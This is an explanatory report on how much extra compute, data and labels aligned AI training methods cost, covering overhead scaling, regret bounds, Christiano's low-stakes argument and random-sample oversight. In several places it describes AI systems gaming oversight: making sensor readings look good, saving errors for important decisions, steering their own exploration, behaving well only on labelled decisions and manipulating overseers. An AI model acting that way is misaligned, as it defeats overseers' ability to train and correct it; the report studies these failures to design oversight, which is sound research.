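# Training competitiveness: how much extra compute and data an aligned training method may cost

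## The requirement and how its cost is counted

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that do what the people overseeing them want. Training methods that aim for this may need more computing power, data or human attention than ordinary training, so a developer under pressure may settle for ordinary training. Researchers call an aligned method competitive if it produces a system about as capable as ordinary training would, using only modestly more of these resources.

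Much of the requirement's present form comes from Paul Christiano, an alignment theorist who later founded the research institute ARC. Christiano remarked that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI system, since one can build a spreadsheet instead. But that sacrifices nearly everything, and the open question is how much a developer has to sacrifice for safety. Christiano wanted methods that sacrifice almost nothing. This rules out methods that need a lot of extra compute, methods that need new engineering for every application, and methods that work only if developers give up some powerful technique.

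### The benchmark and its aligned counterpart

Measuring the sacrifice requires a comparison, and *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017) compares a benchmark AI with an "aligned analog". The benchmark is made from whatever hardware, network designs and learning algorithms currently give the best results. The analog should be nearly as efficient, and should stay so as these ingredients improve. In this report, the *unaligned benchmark* is the best ordinary training method, and the *aligned method* is its intended replacement. "Unaligned" means that nobody has tried to make the benchmark's products harmless, though they might turn out to be. *Overhead* is the extra resources the aligned method needs to reach the benchmark's performance, as a fraction of the resources the benchmark uses. Learning theory uses *regret* to measure how far a learner falls short of a standard, and most of the mathematics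 of competitiveness relies on this measure.

In 2018 Christiano described a concrete benchmark. An agent plans by searching over sequences of actions, much as AlphaZero searches over moves. One network predicts what the agent's sensors will record after each sequence, and another predicts how highly human judges would score that record. Christiano thought such a system could decisively outcompete people if its networks were powerful enough. He also expected it to go wrong, because it is often easier to make the sensor record look good than to make the world good. An aligned version would have to remove that fault and keep nearly all of the planning ability.

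Comparing an aligned method with a particular benchmark has a weakness. Even if researchers find aligned counterparts for techniques A and B, someone may combine A and B into an unaligned system that neither counterpart can match. When a critic raised this, Christiano agreed that some combinations would bring new problems, and proposed to work through techniques and their combinations in the order developers seemed likely to deploy them. He also suspected that some lines of AI research have no competitive aligned counterpart, and that demonstrating this would persuade people to handle them with care. Overhead therefore depends on the benchmark as well as the aligned method, and can rise when someone improves the benchmark.

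Hubinger (2020) set a different standard in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*. A method is *training competitive* if a team, or group of teams, with a reasonable lead could use it "without completely throwing away that lead". Hubinger distinguished this from performance competitiveness, which concerns whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI to do. A method may have either property without the other.

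Under Hubinger's definition, unlike Christiano's, the permissible overhead depends on a team's competitive position. A method that delays a project by three months is training competitive for a team a year ahead of its rivals but not for a team two weeks ahead. A laboratory experiment therefore cannot establish by itself that a method is training competitive, even after a separate calculation has converted the method's overhead into lost time.

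### What training consists of

The costs are easier to understand if one knows roughly how developers build a large AI model. The model is a network of simple processing units joined by connections, and each connection has an adjustable strength called its weight. Developers set the weights with gradient descent, a procedure that runs the model on some examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes all those changes at once. It repeats these steps an enormous number of times.

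Pretraining applies this to a vast, general dataset. For a language model, the task is usually to predict the next fragment of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and uses more data and computation than any other. Post-training then shapes the base model for use. Part of it is more gradient descent on chosen examples of good behaviour. Another part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task repeatedly, receives a score for each attempt, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from human judgements, or from an automatic check where one exists, as with a mathematics problem that has a known answer.

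Most alignment methods intervene in post-training, though nothing in the definition of competitiveness requires it.

### What can cost more

People most often quote the extra computation an aligned method needs, because computation converts easily into money. The method may also need more ordinary data, meaning text, images or recorded experience that no one has to judge. It may need more labels, each of which is one judgement or demonstration from the overseer (a human, or a human working with AI assistants). It may take more calendar time even when the amount of computation hardly changes. It may also need research effort, sometimes repeatedly. If a method breaks each time the underlying networks improve, its users have to keep paying researchers to repair it.

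Hubinger's assessments of particular proposals show how the need for extra data and compute varies. One proposal trains agents by reinforcement learning in an environment that rewards cooperation and honesty. This could take far more data and compute than training on text, because the agent has to generate its own experience and learns little from each piece of it. The features that make the environment good for moral training may also make it harder to simulate. But if powerful AI turns out to need reinforcement learning anyway, the benchmark method would need most of the same data and compute, and the comparison with text training would be irrelevant.

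Another proposal is to train a model to imitate a human who answers questions with the model's help, pausing at intervals so that the human, assisted by an earlier version of the model, can inspect the new one for signs of deception. Hubinger thought the imitation would probably be competitive for intellectual work, though not for skills such as fine motor control. He worried more about the inspections. If training does not naturally produce models transparent enough to pass them, the project may stall, however much compute is available.

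The timing of a cost also matters, because developers pay for training once per model but pay to run the model every time someone uses it. In an invented example, a benchmark model costs 100 units to train and 300 to run over its lifetime. A method that adds 50% to the training cost adds 50 units, or 12.5% of the total, while one that adds 20% to the cost of every answer adds 60 units, or 15%. If use doubles, the first method's share falls to about 7% and the second's rises to about 17%. Running costs have become more important lately because developers now get much of their improvement from letting models reason at length before they answer.

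In his own proposals, Christiano tries to shift the overhead to training. In one of them, an overseer might spend several hours and hundreds of queries to AI assistants evaluating a decision that the system made in a minute. Doing this for every decision would be impractical, so the overseer evaluates only a sample, which serves as training data. The trained system then acts at its normal speed without consulting anyone. This leaves no overhead at use, so the method's competitiveness depends on how many of these evaluations training requires.

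### How overhead changes as systems grow

A single measurement gives the overhead for only one size of system. The systems that worry alignment researchers are mostly larger than the ones available for experiments, so for them it matters more how the overhead changes with size. If the benchmark needs an amount C of compute or data and the aligned method needs fC, then f is the overhead factor, and f = 1.1 means 10% more.

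Overhead is *additive* if the extra cost is a fixed amount a, whatever the size of the system. Then f = 1 + a/C, which approaches 1 as C grows. It is *multiplicative* if f stays constant: an aligned system costs, say, a fifth more at every scale. It is *sublinear* if the extra cost may grow but grows more slowly than C, so that the extra cost as a share of C shrinks towards zero. Additive overhead is the extreme case of sublinear overhead. With invented figures the three look like this:

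| Benchmark cost C | Additive: 50 units extra | Multiplicative: f = 1.2 | Sublinear: 5√C extra |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 20% | 0.5% |

Of the three methods, the multiplicative one needs the fewest training resources at the smallest size but the most at the two larger sizes. An experimenter who tested only the smallest size would pick the multiplicative method.

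Christiano counted an alignment strategy as successful if its overhead is sublinear, meaning that the fraction of resources that goes to alignment research and extra running costs falls towards zero as AI systems become more powerful. At times he set a stricter goal, a modest additive overhead that depends on neither the difficulty of the problem nor the capability of the AI. In one exchange he asked for a recipe that would align any given AI design with a constant amount of extra work, then withdrew this as too strong and settled for a sublinear amount.

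In reply to people who expected a steep trade-off between safety and performance, Christiano granted that safety in the everyday sense involves some overhead. He wanted to prevent a narrower failure, in which a system ends up in control of a large share of the world's resources, and he saw no obvious reason why preventing it should add 100% overhead when the figure might as easily be 1%. He guessed that the overhead is sublinear, but conceded that several unsolved obstacles in his own approach might yet lead to a proof that it is multiplicative. This was an argument about where the burden of proof lies, with hardly any evidence on either side, and Christiano later wrote that theory could at best show the extra difficulty to be bounded. Experiments have to determine whether the aligned method needs 1.01 times or 101 times as much compute and data.

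The criterion also describes only a limit ("towards zero"), while developers build particular systems on particular budgets. A method with an additive overhead equal to a thousand of today's largest training runs would satisfy the criterion but be of no use to anyone for a long time.

For a particular system one needs a tolerance, and Christiano's was looser than his goal of zero overhead. He suspected that society could coordinate well enough to cope if aligned AI were 10% more expensive (f = 1.1), or maybe even twice as expensive (f = 2). He did not derive these figures, and the overheads they allow differ tenfold, so they are best read as rough estimates. He still aimed for zero, partly as a matter of intellectual discipline, because it is fairly easy to see whether a proposal is plausibly competitive and very hard to say how far an uncompetitive one falls short. For example, if a strategy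 forbids some technique, nobody knows in advance how much that technique would have helped. He also expected many designs with seemingly minor inefficiencies to prove unworkable in practice.

ARC's current plan is to estimate from a model's internal structure how often it would fail catastrophically, and then to train against that estimate. A researcher there, describing the plan, hopes for an aligned system at "a manageable alignment tax" (a common name for overhead), but doesn't say how much would be manageable.

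### From one stage to the whole

The claim that a method is ten per cent more expensive means little without a baseline. Experimenters usually measure the extra cost of only the stage they changed, but developers care about the total cost of training.

Suppose a training stage uses a share s of the total compute C, and the aligned method multiplies that stage's compute by m. The other stages still use (1 − s)C, and the changed stage now uses msC. The new total is C(1 + s(m − 1)), so the total overhead is s(m − 1). A method that quadruples a stage's compute adds 3% to the total if the stage originally accounted for 1% of compute, and 150% if it accounted for half.

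Rearranging the formula gives the most a stage can grow under a given tolerance. If the total may rise by 10%, a stage that makes up 1% of it can grow to eleven times its original size, while a stage that makes up 50% can grow to only 1.2 times. If the total may double, the limits are 101 times and three times.

For years, alignment methods were applied in training stages that used a small share of the total compute, but for at least some models that share is now large. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026), the announcement of a coding model, reports that post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model, after a twentyfold increase in reinforcement learning over the previous version. If the twentyfold increase refers to compute, reinforcement learning makes up nearly all of post-training, and post-training only just overtook pretraining, then post-training grew from about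 5% of total compute to about 50% between the two versions. A method that quadrupled post-training compute would have added about 14% to the earlier model's total and 150% to the later one's.

The choice of total can equally make the overhead look smaller. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated the share of AI companies' R&D compute spending that goes to the training runs that produce released models. Their estimates were 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024 and, over roughly the following year, 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and similar work. An overhead of 150% on the final run is therefore about 14% of the larger total at OpenAI, 18% at Z.ai and 34% at MiniMax. The estimates cover only three companies, have wide margins of error, and measure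 spending, which may not be proportional to the number of calculations. The overhead would also be a larger share of the total to the extent that developers used the aligned method in their experiments too, as they would probably have to in order to learn how it behaves.

The same formula works for any resource, provided that s is the stage's share of that resource. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that post-training takes a moderate amount of computation but a great deal of human labour, although synthetic data is reducing the labour needed. If post-training is a small share of a model's compute, a method that needs four times as many labels may add little to the total compute yet nearly quadruple the human work. If the overseers are scarce experts who cannot judge any faster, the method also quadruples the time it takes to collect the labels.

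## What a regret bound promises, and against which benchmark

The number of evaluations an aligned method needs depends on how good its product has to be, and learning theorists usually settle that by comparison. They fix a *comparison class*, a set of N *policies*, where a policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. A learner then makes T decisions one after another, and each decision brings a loss between 0 (perfect) and 1 (as bad as possible). The learner's *regret* is

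regret = learner's total loss − total loss of the best single policy in the class.

The "best" policy here is the one that, in hindsight, has the lowest total loss over all T decisions. Dividing the regret by T gives the average regret per decision, d. If a learner loses 230 over 1,000 decisions and the best policy would have lost 200, the regret is 30 and d is 0.03.

A regret bound is a proven upper limit on this difference. The limit is relative, so if every policy in the class performs badly, a learner with no regret may perform badly too.

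### The Hedge algorithm

*Machine Learning Theory 2026* (Koolen, 2026) treats learning as a game in which an opponent controls the data and can choose every loss to hurt the learner. The obvious strategy of copying whichever policy has the best record so far fails in this game. With two policies, the opponent can make the current leader lose 1 and the other lose 0 in every round. The lead then keeps switching between them, so over T rounds the learner loses nearly T while each policy loses only about T/2.

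Hedge, a version of the weighted-majority algorithm, avoids this by spreading its bets:

1. Give every policy a weight of 1.
2. Pick a policy at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and do what it recommends.
3. Observe the loss that every policy would have had in this round, whether or not it was the one picked.
4. Multiply each policy's weight by e^(−η × its loss), where the learning rate η sets how sharply the learner reacts. Return to step 2.

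Suppose η is 0.5 and three policies have losses of 0, 0.5 and 1 in the first round. Their weights become 1, 0.78 and 0.61, and their chances of being selected go from a third each to 42%, 33% and 25%. A policy that keeps failing will soon have almost no influence, but it can recover if the others start to fail.

The proof follows the total weight of all the policies, which starts at N. If the best policy's total loss is L\*, its own weight ends at e^(−ηL\*), so the total can't be smaller than that. Meanwhile, every loss the learner suffers shrinks the total. A standard inequality shows that each round multiplies it by at most e^(−η × learner's expected loss + η²/8). If the learner's expected losses add up to L, then after T rounds

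e^(−ηL\*) ≤ N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8).

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

L − L\* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

Raising the learning rate η reduces the term (ln N)/η, which comes from not knowing at the start which policy is best, but increases the term ηT/8, which comes from overreacting to single rounds. Setting η to √(8 ln N / T) minimizes their sum, and the bound on expected regret becomes √((T ln N)/2).

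For a million policies, the bound is about 263 over 10,000 decisions, or 0.026 per decision, and about 2,628 over a million decisions, or 0.0026 per decision. The total grows with the square root of T, so the average per decision falls towards zero as T grows. The size of the class matters much less, since going from a million policies to a trillion raises the bound by only 41%. Koolen also shows that no learner can improve on the order √(T ln N) against the worst opponent.

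Hedge needs little data but a lot of computation, because it stores a weight for every policy. *Provable Regret Bounds for Deep Online Learning and Control* (Chen, Minasyan and colleagues, 2021) points out that with 2^k policies the regret grows only as √(Tk), but Hedge has to maintain 2^k weights. Nobody could run it over all possible settings of a neural network. Hedge shows how little data a learner needs in principle, and a practical method has to come close to that in some other way.

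### Learning only from what one tries

Step 3 of Hedge requires the learner to see how every policy would have done. In prediction this is easy, because the learner can score every forecast against the next data point. But if an AI system carries out one plan and a human scores the result, nobody finds out how the other plans would have scored. Learning theorists call this bandit feedback, after a gambler who sees only the payout of the slot machine whose arm they pulled.

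According to Christiano's *Online guarantees and AI control*, regret is logarithmic in the size of the policy class when a learner can evaluate policies without using them, and typically linear when it can't. For example, if one of N policies always succeeds and the others always fail, a learner that must try them one by one may fail N − 1 times before it finds the good one. When losses are noisy or an opponent controls them, one trial per policy is not enough. *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) says that EXP3, the standard algorithm, has regret of up to about 2√(NT ln N) if every policy amounts to a different action. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives the best achievable order as √(NT), so at a fixed T the regret grows with the square root of N rather than its logarithm.

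In a middle case, many policies choose among a few actions, so trying an action tests every policy that would have recommended it. Chase, Ito and Mehalel (2025), in *A Tight Lower Bound for Non-stochastic Multi-armed Bandits with Expert Advice*, proved that with K actions and N policies the best possible regret is of order √(TK ln(N/K)). In their hard case, the policies fall into about K/2 groups, each with two actions of its own, and one policy in one group is slightly better than chance. Trials in one group give no information about the others, so the learner has to investigate each group separately, which produces the factor K.

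For a million policies and 100 million decisions, and ignoring constant factors in the two bandit rows, the figures are:

| What the learner sees | Order of regret | Total | Per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of all policies | √((T ln N)/2) | 26,000 | 0.0003 |
| Loss of the action tried, 10 actions shared by all policies | √(TK ln(N/K)) | 107,000 | 0.001 |
| Loss of the action tried, a different action for each policy | √(NT) | 10,000,000 | 0.1 |

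The kind of feedback an overseer gives therefore matters a great deal, because a demonstration of the right answer tests every policy at once, while a score for one long and unusual plan may test hardly any policy except the one that produced it. The next section covers how many labels each kind requires.

### Why Christiano prefers online guarantees

All these bounds hold for any sequence of losses, which makes them *online* guarantees. Under the more familiar *batch* guarantee, a system does almost as well on average as the best policy in the class, provided that the data it meets in use come from the same source as its training data. Christiano considered the batch guarantee much weaker and nearly impossible to use rigorously, because the data a system meets in use normally differ from its training data. He judged the online guarantee almost as easy to achieve as the batch one.

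Koolen illustrates the difficulty with a clothing company that uses past sales to predict which shirt people will buy in spring. It predicts a flower print, mass-produces it and makes a huge profit. The following spring hardly anyone buys flower prints, because the company's production has changed people's tastes. An AI system that acts in the world will often alter its future data in the same way.

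Regret usually compares policies on the situations and scores that the learner met, even though a different policy would have led to different ones, as in this example. One can instead require the learner to account for how its actions change the way people will score it. Christiano thought the usual version was easier to achieve and probably more useful for controlling AI. A plausible reason is that a system that models its effect on its overseer's judgement has an incentive to manipulate that judgement.

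An online guarantee requires feedback for as long as the system makes decisions. It doesn't cover a system trained on questions people can answer and then used, without further labels, on questions they can't. Christiano was sceptical of plans that depend on this transfer, because many different models fit the same training answers and it is hard even to state which one is right. He also conceded that online guarantees describe real algorithms only crudely.

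### Human policies and larger classes

A bound is only as useful as its benchmark. Christiano's *The Steering Problem*, first written in 2014, uses a human being as the benchmark. Christiano supposed that developers had components as good as a particular person, Hugh, at well-defined tasks such as answering questions or learning from examples. He asked whether they could use these components to build a program as useful as a well-motivated Hugh. To pass, the program would have to replace Hugh in any project without requiring much more time, computation or human labour, so the problem already includes a competitiveness requirement.

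Hugh is a convenient benchmark because people have a fair idea of what a well-motivated person would do. But a system that only imitates Hugh can never do better than Hugh. Christiano recognised that the benchmark disappears above human level. For systems beyond that level, he asked that they work towards their owners' interests and be nearly as effective as the best goal-directed systems one could build from the same abilities.

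The comparison class of learning theory is more flexible. It could contain every strategy that a living human could carry out, or every simple statistical rule of some kind, or every setting of a large network's weights. Whatever the class, the aligned method's shortfall against the unaligned benchmark has two parts:

shortfall = (loss of best aligned policy in class − loss of unaligned benchmark) + regret relative to that aligned policy,

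with every quantity an average per decision. More training reduces the regret. It does nothing about what the class lacks.

In an invented example, the unaligned system has an average loss of 0.10. One developer uses a class of 1,000 human policies, the best of which has a loss of 0.30. Another uses a class of a trillion policies, including an aligned superhuman one with a loss of 0.12. Both run Hedge for 10,000 decisions.

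| Class | What the class lacks | Regret, at most | Shortfall, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human policies | 0.20 | 0.019 | 0.219 |
| 10¹² policies, some superhuman | 0.02 | 0.037 | 0.057 |

The larger class doubles the regret bound and still leaves about a quarter of the shortfall. After a million decisions, the figures would be 0.202 and 0.024. The developer using the human class could truthfully report a regret of at most 0.002 per decision, even though the system's average loss could be about three times that of the unaligned one.

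The loss also has to measure what the overseers want. If the loss rewards looking good to the overseers, and the class contains policies that merely look good, then the best policy by that loss may be one of those. A learner with low regret will then perform about as well as that policy by the same faulty measure.

### The predictor that saves up for its mistakes

Even when the loss is accurate, the total may not show where the errors fall. Christiano gave the example of a predictor, Predict, that does at least as well overall as any human but may otherwise behave as badly as possible. Predict can forecast some trivial detail in its data that looks random to people. Each correct forecast puts it a point ahead of them, and it loses a point by making a completely wrong prediction when someone relies on it for an important decision.

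Suppose Predict makes 10,000 predictions about trivia with an average loss of 0.3, where a human's would be 0.5. Its total loss is then 2,000 lower than the human's. If it next makes 1,000 important predictions and gets every one completely wrong, where the human would have got them all right, its total loss is still 1,000 lower, so its regret against the human is negative.

Christiano thought this was a very unnatural way for a predictor to behave and proposed ruling it out by changing the benchmark. The new comparison class contains simple modifications of Predict, such as every strategy a human could carry out while consulting it. One such strategy uses Predict for the trivia and human judgement for the important questions. It does 1,000 better than Predict alone, so Predict now has a regret of 1,000, which violates any reasonable bound. Christiano called the approach "unsatisfying".

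The repair limits such failures but does not eliminate them. With a million combinations in the class, a bound the size of Hedge's would allow a regret of about 276 over these 11,000 predictions, enough for 276 complete failures on important questions. That is tolerable only if no set of 276 decisions matters very much.

### The low-stakes argument

In 2021 Christiano made that condition an assumption. A situation is *low-stakes* if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system. This requires that AI systems cannot corrupt their training or seize resources before retraining changes their behaviour. Christiano wanted to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from that of preventing rare disasters, where one mistake cannot be undone. He did not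 claim that the assumption holds in the real world.

He changed the benchmark from a human or a fixed policy to an aligned model that is competitive with the model in training. This aligned counterpart improves as the model does, so the first part of the shortfall stays small by definition. The main task is then to show that such a counterpart exists and that training can find it.

At step t, the actual model outputs yₜ, and its aligned counterpart would have output aₜ. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected value of the future if the system outputs y at step t and *behaves in an aligned way ever after*. Let ρ be the largest difference that any single output can make to Uₜ, and let k be the retraining delay, meaning that the system's decision at step t + k can use all data up to step t.

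The italicised clause makes the argument work. If the system outputs yₜ and is aligned from then on, its next output is aₜ₊₁, so

Uₜ(yₜ) = Uₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁).

Now add up what the system loses at each step by not doing what its counterpart would have done:

[U₁(a₁) − U₁(y₁)] + [U₂(a₂) − U₂(y₂)] + [U₃(a₃) − U₃(y₃)] + …

Since U₁(y₁) equals U₂(a₂), those two terms cancel, and so does every later pair. This leaves U₁(a₁), the value of being aligned throughout, minus the value of what the system actually did. If full alignment is worth 100, and three decisions lose 2, 0 and 1, the value goes from 100 to 98, stays at 98 and ends at 97, so the total loss of 3 is the sum of the separate losses. The long-run loss from imperfect alignment is therefore a sum of one-step losses, each no larger than ρ, and an online learner can control this sum. The definition of U also resolves the problem in Koolen's shirt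 example, because U already counts the effect of each output on later situations.

If the loss is convex and the aligned counterpart stays fixed, gradient descent keeps the sum within order ρk√T. With a retraining delay of k = 10 steps and T = 1,000,000 decisions, the bound is 10,000ρ, ignoring constants, or 1% of the worst possible total. With a delay of 1,000 steps, the bound equals the worst possible total, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is informative only when T is much larger than k².

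Even when stakes are low, Christiano thought that AI could do enormous damage through thousands of small changes if people couldn't understand any of them. No one can compute U exactly either, because some consequences take years to appear. He accepted that the guarantee would have to be weaker in practice, covering only what people can expect given what they know now, rather than every possible course of events.

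Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use this argument to sketch how a developer might argue that a system doing AI research in an isolated data centre is safe. The system works for, say, 12 hours and sends out a report, and then the developers reset the data centre. Every answer and action goes to a debate between AI systems, which supplies the training signal for regular updates. Buhl and colleagues think the low-stakes assumption is plausible in this setting, partly because they assume the system is not extremely superhuman. Their argument also requires human judgements without large systematic errors, and evidence that the model tries the strategies that would earn high rewards. A model might avoid some strategies so that training does not reinforce them. Ordinary bandit bounds assume that the learning algorithm decides what to explore,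 and Buhl and colleagues don't yet know how to guarantee sufficient exploration when the model can influence it.

### Neural networks and the missing proof

The proof of the bound of order ρk√T requires a convex loss. A loss is convex if its graph curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl, so that moving downhill always leads towards the best point. The loss of a neural network is not convex as a function of its weights, so the proof fails for neural networks even when the stakes are low.

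Christiano replied that if gradient descent can't find the best network, the failure hurts the unaligned system as well as the aligned one. Competitiveness requires low regret relative to the "best learnable model", and he thought the case for that was heuristic but sound. Any satisfactory alignment method would in any case have to explain why a model's aligned counterpart is not much harder to find than the model itself. He said he would change his mind if experiments showed that online bounds were a problem, but he knew of none that did.

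This is a reasonable reply about overhead, since it requires only parity between the two systems. It is less convincing as a guarantee that the aligned system will keep adapting, and in later theory "learnable" is a stricter condition than it sounds. Chen and colleagues proved a regret bound for neural networks, but only for extremely wide ones whose weights stay close to their random starting values. The required width grows roughly as the 36th power of the number of arbitrary examples the network must be able to fit, so doubling that number multiplies the width by almost 70 billion.

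In *Online Learning on Hidden-Convex Losses via Algorithmic Equivalence*, Barakat, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2026) studied losses that are not convex in the learner's variables but become convex after a change of variables that the learner doesn't know. They showed that ordinary gradient descent still achieves regret of order √T if the change of variables satisfies a geometric compatibility condition. They also constructed a case where the condition fails and regret grows in proportion to T, so the average regret per round never falls to zero.

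*Tilted Convexity and an Exact Offline-Online Separation* (Pedramfar, Khanna and colleagues, November 2026) bears more directly on Christiano's reply. It describes families of losses in which each loss is easy to minimise alone, yet no efficient online algorithm can achieve sublinear regret on every sequence of them unless NP = RP. Most complexity theorists reject that equality because it would make many apparently intractable problems easy. The online problem is hard because the best policy in hindsight minimises the *sum* of the losses, and a sum of easy functions can be hard to minimise. An efficient algorithm can still achieve a fixed fraction of the best policy's total gain, up to an error of order √T. So the aligned counterpart has to be learnable from the whole stream of tasks, and showing that a model could learn each task on its own isn't enough. These are worst cases, but learning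 from ordinary training data may be much easier.

Experiments also give some reason for doubt. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained language models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation. After each rotation, they tested how efficiently a copy of the model could learn Vietnamese. Every model eventually became worse at it. The decline began later in larger models, but the delay grew less than in proportion to model size. By extrapolation, a 7-billion-parameter model would start to decline at about 9 trillion tokens (fragments of text). Three of the smaller models also deteriorated when all eight languages were mixed together throughout training.

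Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, found that networks trained on image and synthetic text tasks keep their ability to learn for much longer when the tasks change gradually. They argue that most real environments change this way. Abrupt change may therefore make the loss of plasticity worse in the usual experiments than it would be in deployment, but it can't be the whole explanation, given the decline on mixed languages.

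Neither group measured regret, and the effects on Vietnamese were small. An unaligned system trained for equally long should be affected in the same way, which is Christiano's point about parity. But the low-stakes argument depends on continual retraining to keep the aligned system safe, and an unaligned competitor doesn't have to retrain continually. If developers must periodically restart from a fresher model to keep the aligned system adaptable, the compute for those restarts is part of its overhead.

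## From regret to labels and compute

The bounds in the last section assume that the learner gets feedback on every decision. But labels on a small random sample of its decisions are enough, and the sample does not have to grow with the number of decisions. This is the best formal reason to hope that the overhead of alignment is additive.

### Asking at random

Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2004), in *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction*, studied a forecaster that learns the true answer only when it asks, and may ask only a limited number of times. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, generalised the idea to any algorithm that learns from full feedback. Most of their paper concerns irreversible mistakes, but its first step deals with ordinary ones. Given such an algorithm and a budget of q labels for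 T decisions, the learner repeats three steps:

1. Look at the situation and take the action that the algorithm recommends on the basis of the decisions labelled so far.
2. Toss a biased coin that comes up heads with probability q/T.
3. On heads, ask the overseer for the right action and show the algorithm the example. On tails, leave the algorithm as it is.

If the original algorithm has a regret of at most R(T) over T fully labelled decisions, the new one has an expected regret of at most (T/q) × R(q).

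The proof starts with the labelled decisions, which for the algorithm amount to a complete run of about q decisions. The algorithm's regret on them is therefore at most about R(q). The coin ignores the situation and the action, so these decisions are a fair sample, and each represents T/q decisions in the full run. Multiplying R(q) by T/q gives the bound for the full run. The number of heads varies from run to run, so the proof also needs R to be concave, meaning that each further decision adds no more to the bound than the one before. Most of the technical work deals with an opponent who reacts to earlier labels. Plaut and colleagues show that the labelled decisions are then equivalent to a shorter game against a different opponent, to which the original bound still applies.

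For Hedge, the algorithm that spreads its bets over all N policies, R(q) is √((q ln N)/2). The new bound is therefore

(T/q) × √((q ln N)/2) = T × √(ln N / (2q)).

Dividing by T gives the average regret, d = √(ln N / (2q)), and solving for q gives

q = ln N / (2d²).

T no longer appears in the expression. Similarly, an opinion poll needs about the same sample size for a given precision in a small country as in a large one.

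### The bill

Take a class of N = 2^100 policies, so that 100 yes-or-no answers would be enough to single out the best one, and let d = 0.01. Then ln N is 69.3 and q is about 347,000. If a label costs 1,000 times as much as an ordinary training decision, the labels cost as much as about 347 million ordinary decisions, however long the training run is, and the overhead factor is f = 1 + 1,000q/T.

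| Average regret d | Labels q | Overhead at T = 10⁸ | at T = 10⁹ | at T = 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 87,000 | 87% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | 347,000 | 347% | 35% | 3.5% |
| 0.005 | 1,386,000 | 1,386% | 139% | 14% |

Halving d quadruples the labels. With d at 0.01, the overhead falls below 10% once training exceeds about 3.5 billion decisions.

The compute needed for each label matters as much as the number of labels. Christiano argued that any reasonably effective alignment method could supply the labels, even a slow one. If developers had an aligned system a tenth as efficient as its unaligned counterpart, they could use it to oversee a faster system. Each label would then take about as much compute as 10 ordinary decisions, and the overhead at T = 10⁹ would be 0.35%.

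All this assumes that d and N stay fixed while T grows, but a fixed d may not be good enough. If the benchmark's average loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01 as training gets longer, a shortfall of 0.01 goes from a tenth of that loss to equal to it. Developers may therefore want d to shrink as T grows. If d has to fall as 1/√T, the number of labels grows in proportion to T and the overhead is multiplicative. If d can fall more slowly than that, the overhead is still sublinear. For example, if T grows a hundredfold and d halves, the number of labels quadruples and the overhead relative to T falls to a twenty-fifth of what it was. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that average regret can fall to zero even when the number of queries grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of T, though it then falls very slowly.

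Fixing N is a stronger assumption. If the class contained every setting of a network with a billion 16-bit weights, ln N would be about 11 billion, and the formula would give 55 trillion labels. Networks with more weights usually train on more data, so the number of labels would grow along with the amount of training, and the overhead would be multiplicative again. The additive result requires that the labels be used only to choose among relatively few policies, after a cheaper form of training has done the rest of the learning.

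### What else the theorem assumes

The formula for q holds only if a label shows what every action would have cost, as a demonstration of the right action does when everyone knows how bad each departure from it is. If labels are scores for single actions, the random-query argument still works, but it starts from the weaker bandit bounds of the previous section. With 2^100 policies, d = 0.01, and constants ignored in the last two rows, the numbers of labels are:

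| What a label reveals | Labels needed, in order of magnitude | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of every action | ln N / (2d²) | 347,000 |
| Loss of the action tried, K = 10 actions shared by all policies | K ln(N/K) / d² | 6.7 million |
| Loss of the action tried, a different action for each policy | N / d² | 10³⁴ |

In the worst case, choosing questions more cleverly can improve the first and last rows by at most a constant factor. *On Adaptivity in Information-constrained Online Learning* (2019) proves that, on hard sequences, every strategy with q labels has regret of at least order T√(ln N/q) when a label reveals all losses, and T√(N/q) when it reveals one.

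The learner needs fewer labels if some policy in the class always agrees with the overseer. For yes-or-no decisions, the learner can follow the majority of the policies that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, the learner discards at least half of these policies, so with 2^100 policies it makes at most 100 mistakes. The theorem then gives d = 100/q, so 10,000 labels are enough for d = 0.01, and halving d only doubles the number of labels. Plaut and colleagues rely on this assumption for their later results. It is plausible when the overseer is consistent and the class is rich, but people who label the same example often disagree, and then no policy can match every label.

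The coin must also be unpredictable. If a system could tell in advance which decisions the overseer would label, it might behave well only on those, and the labelled decisions would no longer be a fair sample. The theorem also covers only the number of labels, not the compute. Hedge would still have to keep 2^100 weights, so the compute estimate above assumes that some practical algorithm, presumably gradient descent on a large network, needs about as few labels as Hedge.

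### Correcting a cheap signal

Christiano, who in those years still called the field "AI control", suggested a way to use occasional labels within ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose a cheap signal R is available on every trial, such as how much money the system earned or whether someone pressed a reward button. The overseer's considered judgement A is expensive. Let p = q/T be the fraction of trials that the overseer judges, chosen at random. The system gets R on every trial, and on the judged trials it also gets a correction of (A − R)/p. Its average reward is

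R + p × (A − R)/p = A,

so on average the system trains on the overseer's judgement, however misleading R may be.

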